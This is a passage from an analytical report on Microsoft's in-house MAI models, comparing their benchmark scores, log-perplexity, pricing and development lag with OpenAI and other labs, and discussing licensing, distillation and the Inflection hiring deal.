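| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 80.8 | – | 80.2 | 80.6 | 73.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 46.4 |
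| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.8 | – | – | – | 93.1 |

Microsoft averaged four runs of its own model and took the other models' figures from their developers' documents, so the results weren't all produced under the same test setup. It ran Terminal-Bench without the usual time limits, which can only have helped its model's score. Microsoft attributes the low score on that benchmark to having trained the model on software tasks but not on terminal work.

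Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), called the model "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is fair for this one test, where the two are 0.6 points apart. But Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, which anyone can download, both scored higher than Opus 4.6 on it. Microsoft's engineers were more modest in the technical report, writing that the model "does not lead the field". From the same scores, The Decoder placed the model roughly on a par with DeepSeek V3.2, which was about half a year old. The last column of the table supports that reading. The two models are within two points of each other on three of the four tests they share, and Microsoft's is ahead on contest mathematics.

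Microsoft also ran a second group of tests on both MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model. These comparisons are cleaner because one team tested both models in the same way. MAI-Thinking-1 was far ahead on one test of following precise instructions (69 to 50) and slightly ahead on a test of factual recall (31 to 29). Sonnet was ahead on handling long documents (96 to 90), using software tools (76 to 72) and broad academic knowledge (87 to 85). Sonnet also scored higher on both medical tests (38 to 35 and 49 to 43), an important area for Microsoft, which has made medical diagnosis its leading example of useful superintelligence.

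Microsoft had raters from the data-labelling company Surge AI compare pairs of answers to 1,276 English-language tasks without knowing which model wrote which. Some tasks came from experts and others from the logs of Microsoft's consumer Copilot. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of its comparisons with Sonnet 4.6, tied 6% and lost 45%. Against Opus 4.6, it won 43%, tied 5% and lost 52%.

Microsoft's win over Sonnet was narrow, with an average preference of 0.07 ± 0.06 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Raters also scored separate qualities of each answer, and Microsoft's advantage came from concision, style and tone. The two models were level, within the margin of error, on factual accuracy, completeness and following instructions. Microsoft left out any prompt that needed a coding environment or outside tools, so the test covers only ordinary chat. Answers that are pleasant to read matter a lot in Copilot,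 but they are weak evidence that a model is near the frontier.

**Safety tests.** Microsoft tested the model with about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Simple ones worked 4.4% of the time and the most adaptive ones 26.8%, compared with 26.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 25.1% for Opus 4.6. The Sonnet and Opus figures include their developer's own filtering, so they may understate how often jailbreaks work on the models alone. Microsoft ran no structured tests of dangerous capabilities for this release, so its report doesn't show how close the model came to the leaders at tasks such as assisting with weapons.

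By the time Microsoft published these results, the leaders had moved on from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's June snapshot had GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 at the top. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, 27 points above MAI-Thinking-1, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, got 64.6%. Willison also noted that OpenAI, having just lost badly on SWE-Bench Pro, published an audit estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The timing is convenient for OpenAI, but if even half that many tasks are broken, gaps of a few points mean very little, though a 27-point gap probably still reflects a real difference.

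The June evidence suggests that Microsoft was between about four months and a year behind the frontier. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so on its best test Microsoft was about four months behind a leading model. If its model was really level with DeepSeek V3.2, the lag was about a year, because V3.2 was about six months old and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail the frontier by seven months on average. Customers also had to wait until 12 August for a public preview in Foundry.

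### How to score a model that isn't finished

Since the summer the argument has moved to base models, which can't take most of these tests. Developers score them by how well they predict text they have never seen. The usual measure is log-perplexity, and it works like this:

1. Take some text that was kept out of the training data and split it into tokens.
2. Let the model read the text up to some point and assign a probability to every possible next token.
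3. Look up the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually comes next.
4. Take −ln(p), the negative natural logarithm. This is 0 if the model was certain and right, and it grows as the model is more surprised.
5. Repeat for every token in the text and average the results.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The three surprises are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.03. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.8, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

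Small differences in log-perplexity matter because they add up over a passage. A model whose log-perplexity is lower by 0.058 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 330 times as high (e^5.8). Code and prose contain choices that nobody could predict, so the score can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The score depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because short tokens are each easier to predict than long ones. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers convert the score to bits per byte by dividing the total surprise, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes. At an average of four bytes per token, a log-perplexity of 0.8 would be about 0.29 bits per byte.

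### MAI-Base-2 against open-weight models

Microsoft's October comparison of the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 with open-weight models covered code, question answering, science and mathematics, according to Exame.

The comparison leaves out closed models because calculating log-perplexity requires the probability a model gave to each token, which most companies that sell access to their models don't provide. Microsoft could download DeepSeek's base model and score it, but it couldn't do this with Claude or Gemini. A win over open-weight models therefore can't directly show how close Microsoft is to the frontier.

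Still, the October claim marks progress. In June Microsoft published bits per byte, where lower is better, for MAI-Base-1 and several open models on four private tests. On code from Microsoft's own training software, MAI-Base-1 scored 0.2441. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about the same number of parameters, scored 0.2478, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is larger, scored 0.2401. The three models ranked in the same order on the other three tests. If the October claim is right, Microsoft has since passed DeepSeek V4 Pro.

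Microsoft also claims efficiency. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, the company puts the new model's pre-training at 4 to 12 times as efficient, in FLOP, as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. In *MAI-Thinking-1* the engineers described how they calculate such multiples when they compare their own designs. They train a series of models of increasing size with the baseline method and fit a curve to the results:

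L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the error on unseen text, C is the training compute, and E is the error that would remain however much compute was used. A and α describe how quickly the error falls as compute increases. Researchers can then calculate how much compute the baseline method would need to match the new model's error, and divide that by the compute the new model used.

The result is very sensitive to the estimate of the floor, E. If α were 0.3, halving the distance to the floor would be equivalent to using ten times the compute. A small change in the estimate of E changes that distance, so it can turn a factor of 4 into a much larger one.

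Another company's claim suggests that Microsoft's multiple proves little. Magic, a small American start-up, claims in *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to have matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a larger model, which it says clearly beat every open base model available. Magic's multiple for the same DeepSeek model is 45 on research papers and 127 on mathematics problems. Like Microsoft's, these figures come from the company itself. If they are roughly right, a start-up can beat DeepSeek's base model efficiently, and if they are wrong, Microsoft's could be wrong for similar reasons.

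### Microsoft on OpenAI's scale

On 22 November OpenAI gave outsiders a way to compare Microsoft's base models with closed ones. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity scores since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue for shared limits on development. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models did not train on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Suleyman responded by publishing scores for Microsoft's models on the same test, Faisal reported.

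| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.761 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is e raised to minus the log-perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 was on sale by November, so OpenAI's score fell by 0.110 in about eight months, or 0.014 a month. At that rate, MAI-Base-2 is about four months behind GPT-6.2 and about six months behind the unreleased model, and OpenAI would have released a model with the same score as MAI-Base-2 around the beginning of July. Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in September, two to three months later. The lag between base models is longer than that, because OpenAI must have finished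 pre-training its summer models some time before it sold them.

Microsoft doesn't seem to be catching up on this measure. MAI-Base-2 improved on MAI-Base-1 by 0.059, and Microsoft announced the two about four and a half months apart, so the rate was about 0.013 a month. The true rate is probably lower, since MAI-Base-1 must have been finished well before the June announcement. Microsoft is a few months behind OpenAI and is improving at about the same rate or a little slower.

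At the October staff meeting, Suleyman said MAI-Base-2 had beaten the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute, according to Business Insider. He was comparing the two models only as they were before post-training. The headline of a Russian repost on МирТесен, *Microsoft создала ИИ мощнее GPT-5.6, потратив в четыре раза меньше ресурсов*, overstates this by crediting Microsoft with an AI more powerful than GPT-5.6 itself.

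The published scores fit the quality half of his claim but don't prove it. He is right on this test if the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than 0.819. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, almost exactly when OpenAI would have reached 0.819 if its scores had improved at a steady pace, so a narrow win for Microsoft is about as plausible as a narrow loss. If he is right, Microsoft in October had matched the base of a model released three months earlier.

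Log-perplexity doesn't measure compute, the other half of the claim, and nobody outside the two companies can check how much OpenAI used. Using a quarter as much is plausible, but less impressive than it sounds, because a company that trains later can use newer methods. Magic's figures, if they hold up, imply a much bigger compute saving over DeepSeek.

Suleyman himself says that perplexity scores from different labs are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason is that labs use different tokenizers. This is a smaller problem for Microsoft than for most labs because MAI-Base-1 uses OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, which Microsoft chose for compatibility with its existing tools. Comparisons within OpenAI's own series are more doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*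 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

The choice of test text could favour either company. OpenAI's models may have learned from other code written by the same engineers, which would make the test easier for them. But 55% of the tokens in MAI-Base-1's pre-training were code, so a test made entirely of code favours Microsoft, which might look worse on history or law. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample is small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

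The curve is also uneven. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. The rate of 0.014 a month therefore comes from one unusually fast year, and it converts scores into months only roughly. No other leading lab had published its scores, so the lag is measured only against OpenAI.

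The most important limit of log-perplexity is that it covers only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores but are very different products, because OpenAI spent the time between them on post-training and reasoning. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. According to Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos*, Pachocki accepts that the number doesn't translate directly into real tasks and doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning step by step.

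The base models behind MAI-Thinking-1 and GPT-5.4 are almost tied at 0.878 and 0.871, but the finished GPT-5.4 was 5 points ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, nearly 9 ahead on the science questions and 29 ahead on Terminal-Bench. Some of that gap may come from different test setups, and Microsoft had not trained its model for terminal work. But most of it probably arose after pre-training, where OpenAI has years more practice. Microsoft could therefore have a base model as good as the one behind GPT-5.6 and still end up with a noticeably weaker product.

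Pachocki writes that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once OpenAI's scores fell below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that an upgraded model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics one after another. MAI-Base-2, at 0.819, has not quite reached the first level. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so 0.8 is not a universal threshold. It would still be a mistake to treat 0.819 as safe, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, and if the town-hall claim is right, MAI-Base-2 is at least as good a starting point.

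### The coding models of November

At Ignite, Microsoft compared its new programming model with much more recent models from its competitors. InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's internal tests MAI Code 2 reached 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 and 98% of that of GPT-6.1 Sol, at a much lower price. In Microsoft's blind comparison on everyday programming, interfaces and visualisations, raters preferred MAI Code 2 to GPT-6 Sol in 64% of cases. The Flash version is supposed to match the small models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

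Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so if 96% counts as a near match, Microsoft was about two months behind in everyday programming. That would be the shortest lag it has claimed for a language model, but the evidence is also the weakest so far, because Microsoft both chose and ran the tests.

Stating one model's performance as a percentage of another's can mislead, because the result depends on the test. By the same method, MAI-Thinking-1 had 99% of Opus 4.6's performance on SWE-Bench Pro but 70% on Terminal-Bench. A percentage near 100 can also mean that the tasks were too easy to separate the models. Exame reports that Nadella told investors in July that MAI-Code-1-Flash, which has 5 billion active parameters, matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks. Such a small model probably wasn't near the frontier in general, so it's more likely that common Excel tasks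 don't need a frontier model.

The choice of rivals matters too, because GPT-6.1 Sol was not OpenAI's newest model. Nadella introduced GPT-6.2 to Foundry's customers in the same speech. The blind comparison also included interfaces and visualisations, where appearance counts for a lot. A similar advantage gave MAI-Thinking-1 its narrow win over Sonnet.

A finished general-purpose model built on MAI-Base-2 would be much better evidence, but Microsoft didn't present one at Ignite, or any successor to MAI-Thinking-1 as a general reasoning model. MAI Code 2 may well be built on MAI-Base-2, given its name and date, but it would show only what the base can do after training for coding.

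### A range for the lag

The most reasonable estimate is that a finished, general-purpose Microsoft model would lag OpenAI's best released model by **five to nine months**. The lower end requires that MAI-Base-2 equals the base of GPT-5.6, that Microsoft's post-training is as good as OpenAI's, and that a finished version comes out in December, five months after GPT-5.6. The upper end adds a few months for a later release and for the model falling behind after pre-training, though by less than MAI-Thinking-1 did. How many months to add is a judgement, and the upper half of the range seems likelier than the lower.

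The lag is different for other comparisons. Between base models, it could be as short as three or four months. In everyday programming, it might be two months, if Microsoft's own tests are a fair guide. The lag behind OpenAI's unreleased models is about two months longer than the lag behind its released models.

In Epoch AI's June snapshot, a lag of five to nine months would have put Microsoft among Google, Meta and most of the Chinese developers, well behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

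## Does the program create new capability or repeat what others already have?

Microsoft already has OpenAI's models, under a licence that runs for another six years, and it can buy from several of OpenAI's competitors. A model five to nine months behind OpenAI's is therefore a smaller gain than it would be if Microsoft had no other way to get advanced AI.

### What Microsoft could already use

The October 2025 agreement gives Microsoft separate rights to OpenAI's models and its research. Microsoft may use the models and products through 2032, including any that OpenAI builds after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies didn't define. The research rights cover the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models, as well as models that OpenAI keeps for research or internal use. They expire when the expert panel verifies AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first.

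The agreement defines research narrowly, which favours Microsoft. The definition excludes model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre hardware and software, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them. It has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. In November 2025 Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Microsoft also has full access to OpenAI's program for designing its own chips.

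Microsoft can take a GPT model and keep training it, which is much more than an ordinary customer gets by sending requests to a model on someone else's servers. Nadella described reinforcement learning on top of the GPT family and "mid-training" runs that use Microsoft's own data. In his example, an agent for Excel, Microsoft taught a GPT model to use Excel's formulas and tools directly so that it could find and fix its own mistakes in a spreadsheet.

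Improving Excel this way doesn't come near the compute thresholds, which apply only to building AGI with OpenAI's property. The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so it's unclear whether the 2030 date still stands. When an interviewer suggested in June 2026 that time was running out on this access, Nadella replied that five years remained. That would end it closer to the expiry of the research rights than to the expiry of the licence.

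Microsoft also buys models from Anthropic, under a deal from November 2025. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that every Microsoft product would offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and MAI, as well as any customers bring themselves. Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, started as an adaptation of Anthropic's Cowork. Microsoft's programmers liked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and some were annoyed when the company told their divisions it would cut off access, according to Semafor. Microsoft wanted to cut costs and improve GitHub Copilot by making staff use it.

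Microsoft can also use open-weight models, as it has before. *MAI (Microsoft)*, on systems-analysis.ru, describes MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft released in 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Despite the "MAI" in its name, it is DeepSeek's R1 model with extra post-training by Microsoft.

Without its own frontier models, Microsoft would probably sell the newest GPT models, Claude where customers prefer it, and cheaper models adapted from open-weight or OpenAI models. The best model available to Copilot users would be the same as today.

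Excel gives a rough before-and-after comparison. In November 2025 Nadella's Excel agent ran on a GPT model. By July 2026 a small MAI model was handling live Excel work, and Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) claims, based on user feedback, that the model matched GPT-5.6. If that is accurate, Excel users got roughly what they would have had anyway. Microsoft now has a smaller model that can run on older Nvidia chips.

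MAI-Base-2 looks even more like duplication. Nadella said on the podcast that the last thing he wanted was to use compute in a "just duplicative" way, because Microsoft had the GPT family. Less than a year later, Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 had beaten the base model behind GPT-5.6, code-named Spud according to 凤凰网. Microsoft probably already had the right to use Spud's weights, because GPT-5.6 is a released product. In that case, the training run produced a somewhat better version of something Microsoft already had. The run makes sense only if Microsoft wants something besides the model's abilities, such as the freedom to license it to others or to keep using it after 2032.

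### The strategy of staying behind

Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models* quotes an April 2025 CNBC interview in which Suleyman said that building the best model in the world first would be "very, very expensive" and would duplicate work. Under the alternative, which he called "off-frontier", Microsoft would wait three or six months and then build something cheaper for a specific use. This is economically plausible because the leader pays for the failed experiments, while the follower starts out knowing what is possible and can buy better chips.

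Suleyman's position changed less in 2026 than his statements suggest. In February he had called for models at the "absolute frontier", but around the start of April he told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, "There's actually an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier". He meant that Microsoft gets preview versions of the best models, both for its products and for its in-house development. Albergotti suspected that he was making the best of a bad position. In June Suleyman said that Microsoft had the resources to catch up.

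These statements are consistent if staying behind was always a temporary position. *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an interview from the week of the Build conference, gives some support for that. Asked whether building frontier models had been the plan when Microsoft hired him, Suleyman replied that it had been the plan for the last 18 months. That would be since about December 2024, four months before he told CNBC that Microsoft saw no need to be first. Unless he got the date wrong, this is further evidence that he was presenting a contractual restriction as a choice.

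Microsoft's behaviour is better evidence than its chief's interviews, but so far it doesn't settle the matter. Its general-purpose models lag by five to nine months, longer than the three to six months he recommended in 2025, so they haven't yet caught up to the position Microsoft has supposedly moved beyond. MAI-Base-2 is roughly as good as a model that OpenAI had already turned into a product, which is what a well-funded off-frontier developer would build.

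Microsoft would clearly have abandoned its strategy of staying behind the frontier if it paid for a training run at a scale nobody had tried, without knowing whether it would work. Suleyman wanted to avoid that expense in 2025. If Microsoft took the lead, it would also lose the benefit he described in April 2026, since no other company would have a better model for it to preview. Suleyman no longer argues for staying behind, but Microsoft still follows that strategy.

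Whether a follower adds anything new depends on whether "new" means a capability that nobody has, a capability that nobody else sells at that price, or another organisation that can produce an existing capability. Microsoft's record is quite different on each.

### A capability nobody has

Microsoft has shown no general ability that the leading developers lack. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians have not yet accepted the proof. Suleyman's role in the story was to comment on another company's model and warn that safety should come first.

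Microsoft isn't really aiming at that kind of result. Nadella told Stratechery that its three main domains were coding, security and knowledge work, and that others would probably do the great work in science. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* notes that a model tuned for everyday programming will be worse at advanced mathematics or research, though Microsoft says it is also working on a general-purpose frontier model.

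Microsoft claims some records in narrower fields. It says that MAI Image 2.7 ranks first for image editing. It called MAI-Transcribe-1.5 the best transcription model in the world, based on its average accuracy across 43 languages on a public test, but the same model came third on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. These products are useful, but people who worry about an AI race are not worried about transcription.

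Security is different, because it is an area where advanced AI could do serious harm. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra, a flagship OpenAI model, on CyberGymE2E, a security benchmark. If a small, cheap model really is better at this than the leaders' best, that would be a new capability in the strongest sense. But this is one benchmark, and Microsoft reported the result itself. A general model can also score badly on security tests because it refuses some tasks. *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft is limiting the model to a small group of customers, which is a sensible precaution but leaves fewer people able to check the claim.

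The health model that Microsoft is developing with Mayo Clinic has a better chance of doing something others can't, because it will draw on Mayo's clinical data. The model didn't exist yet when Suleyman promised that it would reach a level that general-purpose systems "simply cannot match".

### A capability nobody else sells at that price

Microsoft has a stronger case on price. These are its own claims from November, and the prices are relative to each rival's:

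| Microsoft's model | Rival | Performance compared with the rival | Price compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | about 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | better on one benchmark | under 2% per task |

OpenAI had already achieved most of MAI Code 2's price advantage over Opus 5.5. If MAI Code 2 costs 40% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% as much as Opus, then Sol costs an eighth as much as Opus. If the two performance figures come from comparable tests, Sol also has about 98% of Opus's performance (0.96 / 0.98), so a customer could already get almost all of Opus's coding ability at an eighth of the price. Microsoft's model reduces the price by a further factor of 2.5, which makes it 20 times cheaper than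 Opus. By the same calculation, Microsoft's Flash model is about 1.5 times cheaper than OpenAI's small model.

A factor of 2.5 is still a real contribution if it holds up. The Indian Express cautions that promotional discounts may explain some of the price advantage. Microsoft is large enough to sell a model below cost for a long time, so a low price doesn't show that the model is cheap to run.

Microsoft's evidence about running costs is also weaker than it looks. In June Microsoft AI announced that an MAI model tuned for Excel was comparable to GPT-5.4 and "up to 10X more efficient". The efficiency figure is a projection, according to a footnote, based on OpenAI's public prices and Microsoft's own, which Microsoft scaled by model size. OpenAI's public prices presumably include a profit margin. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and, since April, no longer pays OpenAI a share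 of revenue. The two companies' statements mention no other fee. If there isn't one, using a GPT model in Excel costs Microsoft mostly computing power, and its own model saves much less than tenfold.

Microsoft also probably didn't need a frontier program to get cheap models. The model in Excel was developed from MAI-Code-1-Flash, the kind of small model that the company's old terms with OpenAI already allowed. Microsoft could also have shrunk one of OpenAI's models or adapted an open one. Nadella made much the same argument on the podcast, saying that a company with good data and good tools could always take an open model and train it further.

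The best argument that the program adds something new is that Microsoft can make a model cheaper if it controls every part of it. Microsoft designs MAI models together with its own Maia 200 chip and claims this gives 1.4 times the performance per watt. Nadella told Stratechery there was no point in building chips without also building a model. But he had also said that Microsoft could use everything in OpenAI's chip program, so some of that saving was available without MAI.

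Cheap models are useful even if they aren't the most capable. Nadella told Stratechery that at Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative, a model with 5 billion parameters delivered the same result as one with 500 billion. Customers who can make that kind of switch can afford to use AI for far more work. Microsoft's models are probably cheaper than what OpenAI already sold, but the discount looks modest, and most of it didn't require training a frontier model.

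### One more organisation able to produce it

The best argument that the program does more than replicate existing models is that building models gives Microsoft the people, software and experience to build the next one, which licensing a model would not. Microsoft's ban on distillation is central to this argument.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a quick way to catch up, and Semafor credits it for the free models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Suleyman won't allow it. "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge," he told Semafor, and he predicted that companies relying on it would reach a dead end. The launch post for MAI-Thinking-1 likewise said that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft's commercial reason is that customers can trust a model trained on clean, licensed data. But it hasn't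 published a full list of its datasets or suppliers, so customers can't fully verify that the data is clean and licensed.

There is little evidence that distillation is a dead end. The open Chinese models beat MAI-Thinking-1 on most of the public tests they shared, so if they relied on distillation, it hadn't held them back yet. They trail the best closed models by several months, but you would expect that gap from developers with fewer chips as well as from developers that learn from those models.

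We can learn more about Microsoft's intentions from its refusal to distil. Distillation alone is a poor way to take the lead, because someone has to build the stronger model first. But a company that planned to stay a few months behind forever would give up a lot by refusing to distil, and Microsoft would give up more than most because it has a licence to some of the best models in the world. The refusal makes most sense if Microsoft expects to do without those models one day.

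Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft avoids distillation while it improves its own models, but that "at the very end" it gets some performance gains from OpenAI's property through "RKLD", followed by reinforcement learning. He expanded the abbreviation as "reverse knowledge distillation", but probably meant a method that uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In ordinary distillation, the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. In the reverse version, the student writes its own answers, and training pushes it away from those that the teacher considers unlikely. If S is the student's probability for each option and T is the teacher's, the two versions minimise different sums over the options:

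ordinary = sum of T × ln(T / S)

reverse = sum of S × ln(S / T)

Suppose the teacher is split evenly between two good answers, and the student gives one of them 99% of the time. The ordinary sum is 1.61 and the reverse sum is 0.64. The reverse version penalizes the student less for favoring its own approach, as long as it avoids answers to which the teacher gives low probability, but it still passes on the teacher's judgement of which answers are good.

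Nadella didn't specify which models get this treatment. He may have meant versions for particular products, in which case the claim about MAI-Thinking-1 could still be true. Microsoft also changed the sentence "We train from scratch" in its June launch post to "We train our reasoning models from scratch." Both versions of the post include the claim that Microsoft doesn't distil from other labs. Most likely, Microsoft's big base models are its own work, and some of the finished products draw partly on OpenAI's work.

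The ban on distillation also doesn't stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods. Microsoft has had rights to OpenAI's confidential research since before MAI-Base-1 existed, and could have learned a great deal from it without copying any model outputs. There's no public evidence that it did, and the compute thresholds would discourage it. But outsiders can't tell how much of its skill Microsoft developed itself, and the clearest evidence will come after the research rights expire.

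Microsoft also publishes more than most American developers of closed models. Its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 gives the model's size and design, explains how Microsoft predicts gains from more compute, and includes unfavorable results. Other developers can learn from this, but DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors also publish their methods, and they give away their model weights.

Microsoft hasn't released most MAI weights publicly, according to systems-analysis.ru. Customers can tune the models in Foundry or through hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten, and at Ignite Microsoft offered to license weights to those who want to adapt them. Nadella agreed with his Stratechery interviewer that such deep customisation was possible only with MAI models. But he later said in the same interview that customers could tune an open-weight model and put it into Copilot, so MAI's advantage here is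 over closed models such as GPT and Claude.

If MAI-Base-2 is better than the open base models, as Microsoft says, the trusted partners who license it will get a better starting point than they could download, although open models may catch up within months. But they won't gain the ability to build the model's successor. A hospital or bank that tunes an MAI model will have its own version of it, and will have to go back to Microsoft for the next base model.

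So the program has added one organisation that can do large-scale pre-training and given a number of others something to adapt, which is the most valuable new thing about it. The organisation is useful to Microsoft even if it never leads, because it protects the company if a supplier raises prices or leaves. The Stack, a technology news site, sees the June models partly as a way to avoid swapping a difficult dependence on OpenAI for a similar one on Anthropic. For everyone else, the organisation's importance depends on how fast it is improving.

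### When a follower catches up

A follower that improves faster than the leader will eventually draw level, however much of its early work was replication. Suppose the leader's score on some measure rises by g points a month and the follower's by r × g. Every month the gap narrows by (r − 1) × g points. Dividing by g turns points into months of lag:

lag after t months = starting lag − (r − 1) × t

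If the follower starts 7 months behind and improves 1.5 times as fast as the leader, the lag shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. At 1.1 times the leader's speed, catching up takes almost six years.

Microsoft has three natural deadlines: its own target of state-of-the-art models by 2027, the end of the research rights in 2030, and the end of the licence in 2032. Counting from early December 2026 to the end of each year, this is how many times as fast as the leader it would have to improve:

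| Starting lag | Level by the end of 2027 | Level by the end of 2030 | Level by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.38 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 7 months | 1.54 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 9 months | 1.69 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

The later deadlines look achievable, since Microsoft would need to improve only 10 to 20 percent faster than OpenAI for several years. The 2027 target is much harder. Suleyman forecasts that frontier compute will grow a thousandfold over three years, or tenfold a year, and says that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability. To improve 1.54 times as fast as a leader whose compute grows tenfold a year, Microsoft would therefore need to increase its own compute by a factor of 10^1.54, or about 35, each year, unless it found better methods than the leader's.

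So far Microsoft isn't gaining on OpenAI. If the log-perplexity scores are a fair guide, its base models improve at most about 95% as fast as OpenAI's, which would add half a month or more to the lag every year. Better post-training could still narrow the gap in finished products.

Even if Microsoft catches up somewhat with its next few models, that trend might not last. A follower can improve quickly because it knows which methods worked and can buy the newest chips. These advantages shrink as it gets closer to the leader, and at the frontier it has to find out for itself what works.

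A follower can also catch up when the leader slows down. If OpenAI's best model stopped improving while Microsoft was 7 months behind, Microsoft would catch up in a little over 7 months at its present rate. If Microsoft only bought its models, it could never catch up this way, because its best model would stop improving when its suppliers' models did.

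## Does it draw scarce researchers away from other developers?

To catch up with OpenAI, Microsoft needs people who have already trained large models, and there aren't many of them. It's hard to say how many it has taken from rivals, because journalists report famous names much more often than headcounts, and no reliable public figure exists for the size of the superintelligence team. Reporters have identified groups of hires totaling roughly 100 people since early 2024. More than half of them came from Inflection, a start-up that was struggling to keep up with the leaders.

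### The Inflection deal

Suleyman, Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022, and it built its own language models and a chatbot, Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 employees without buying the company, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Both companies confirmed to Fast Company, in *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*, that Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to sell Inflection's model through Azure and $33 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. An insider put the whole deal, including pay, above $1 billion.

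The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the hiring. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) says that "almost all" of the team moved, but the published version leaves out the exact number. Microsoft argued that employees had simply resigned and accepted individual offers, as people do in any labour market. The CMA treated the deal as a merger anyway, because it believed Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how and projects already under way, which it couldn't have assembled by hiring people one at a time.

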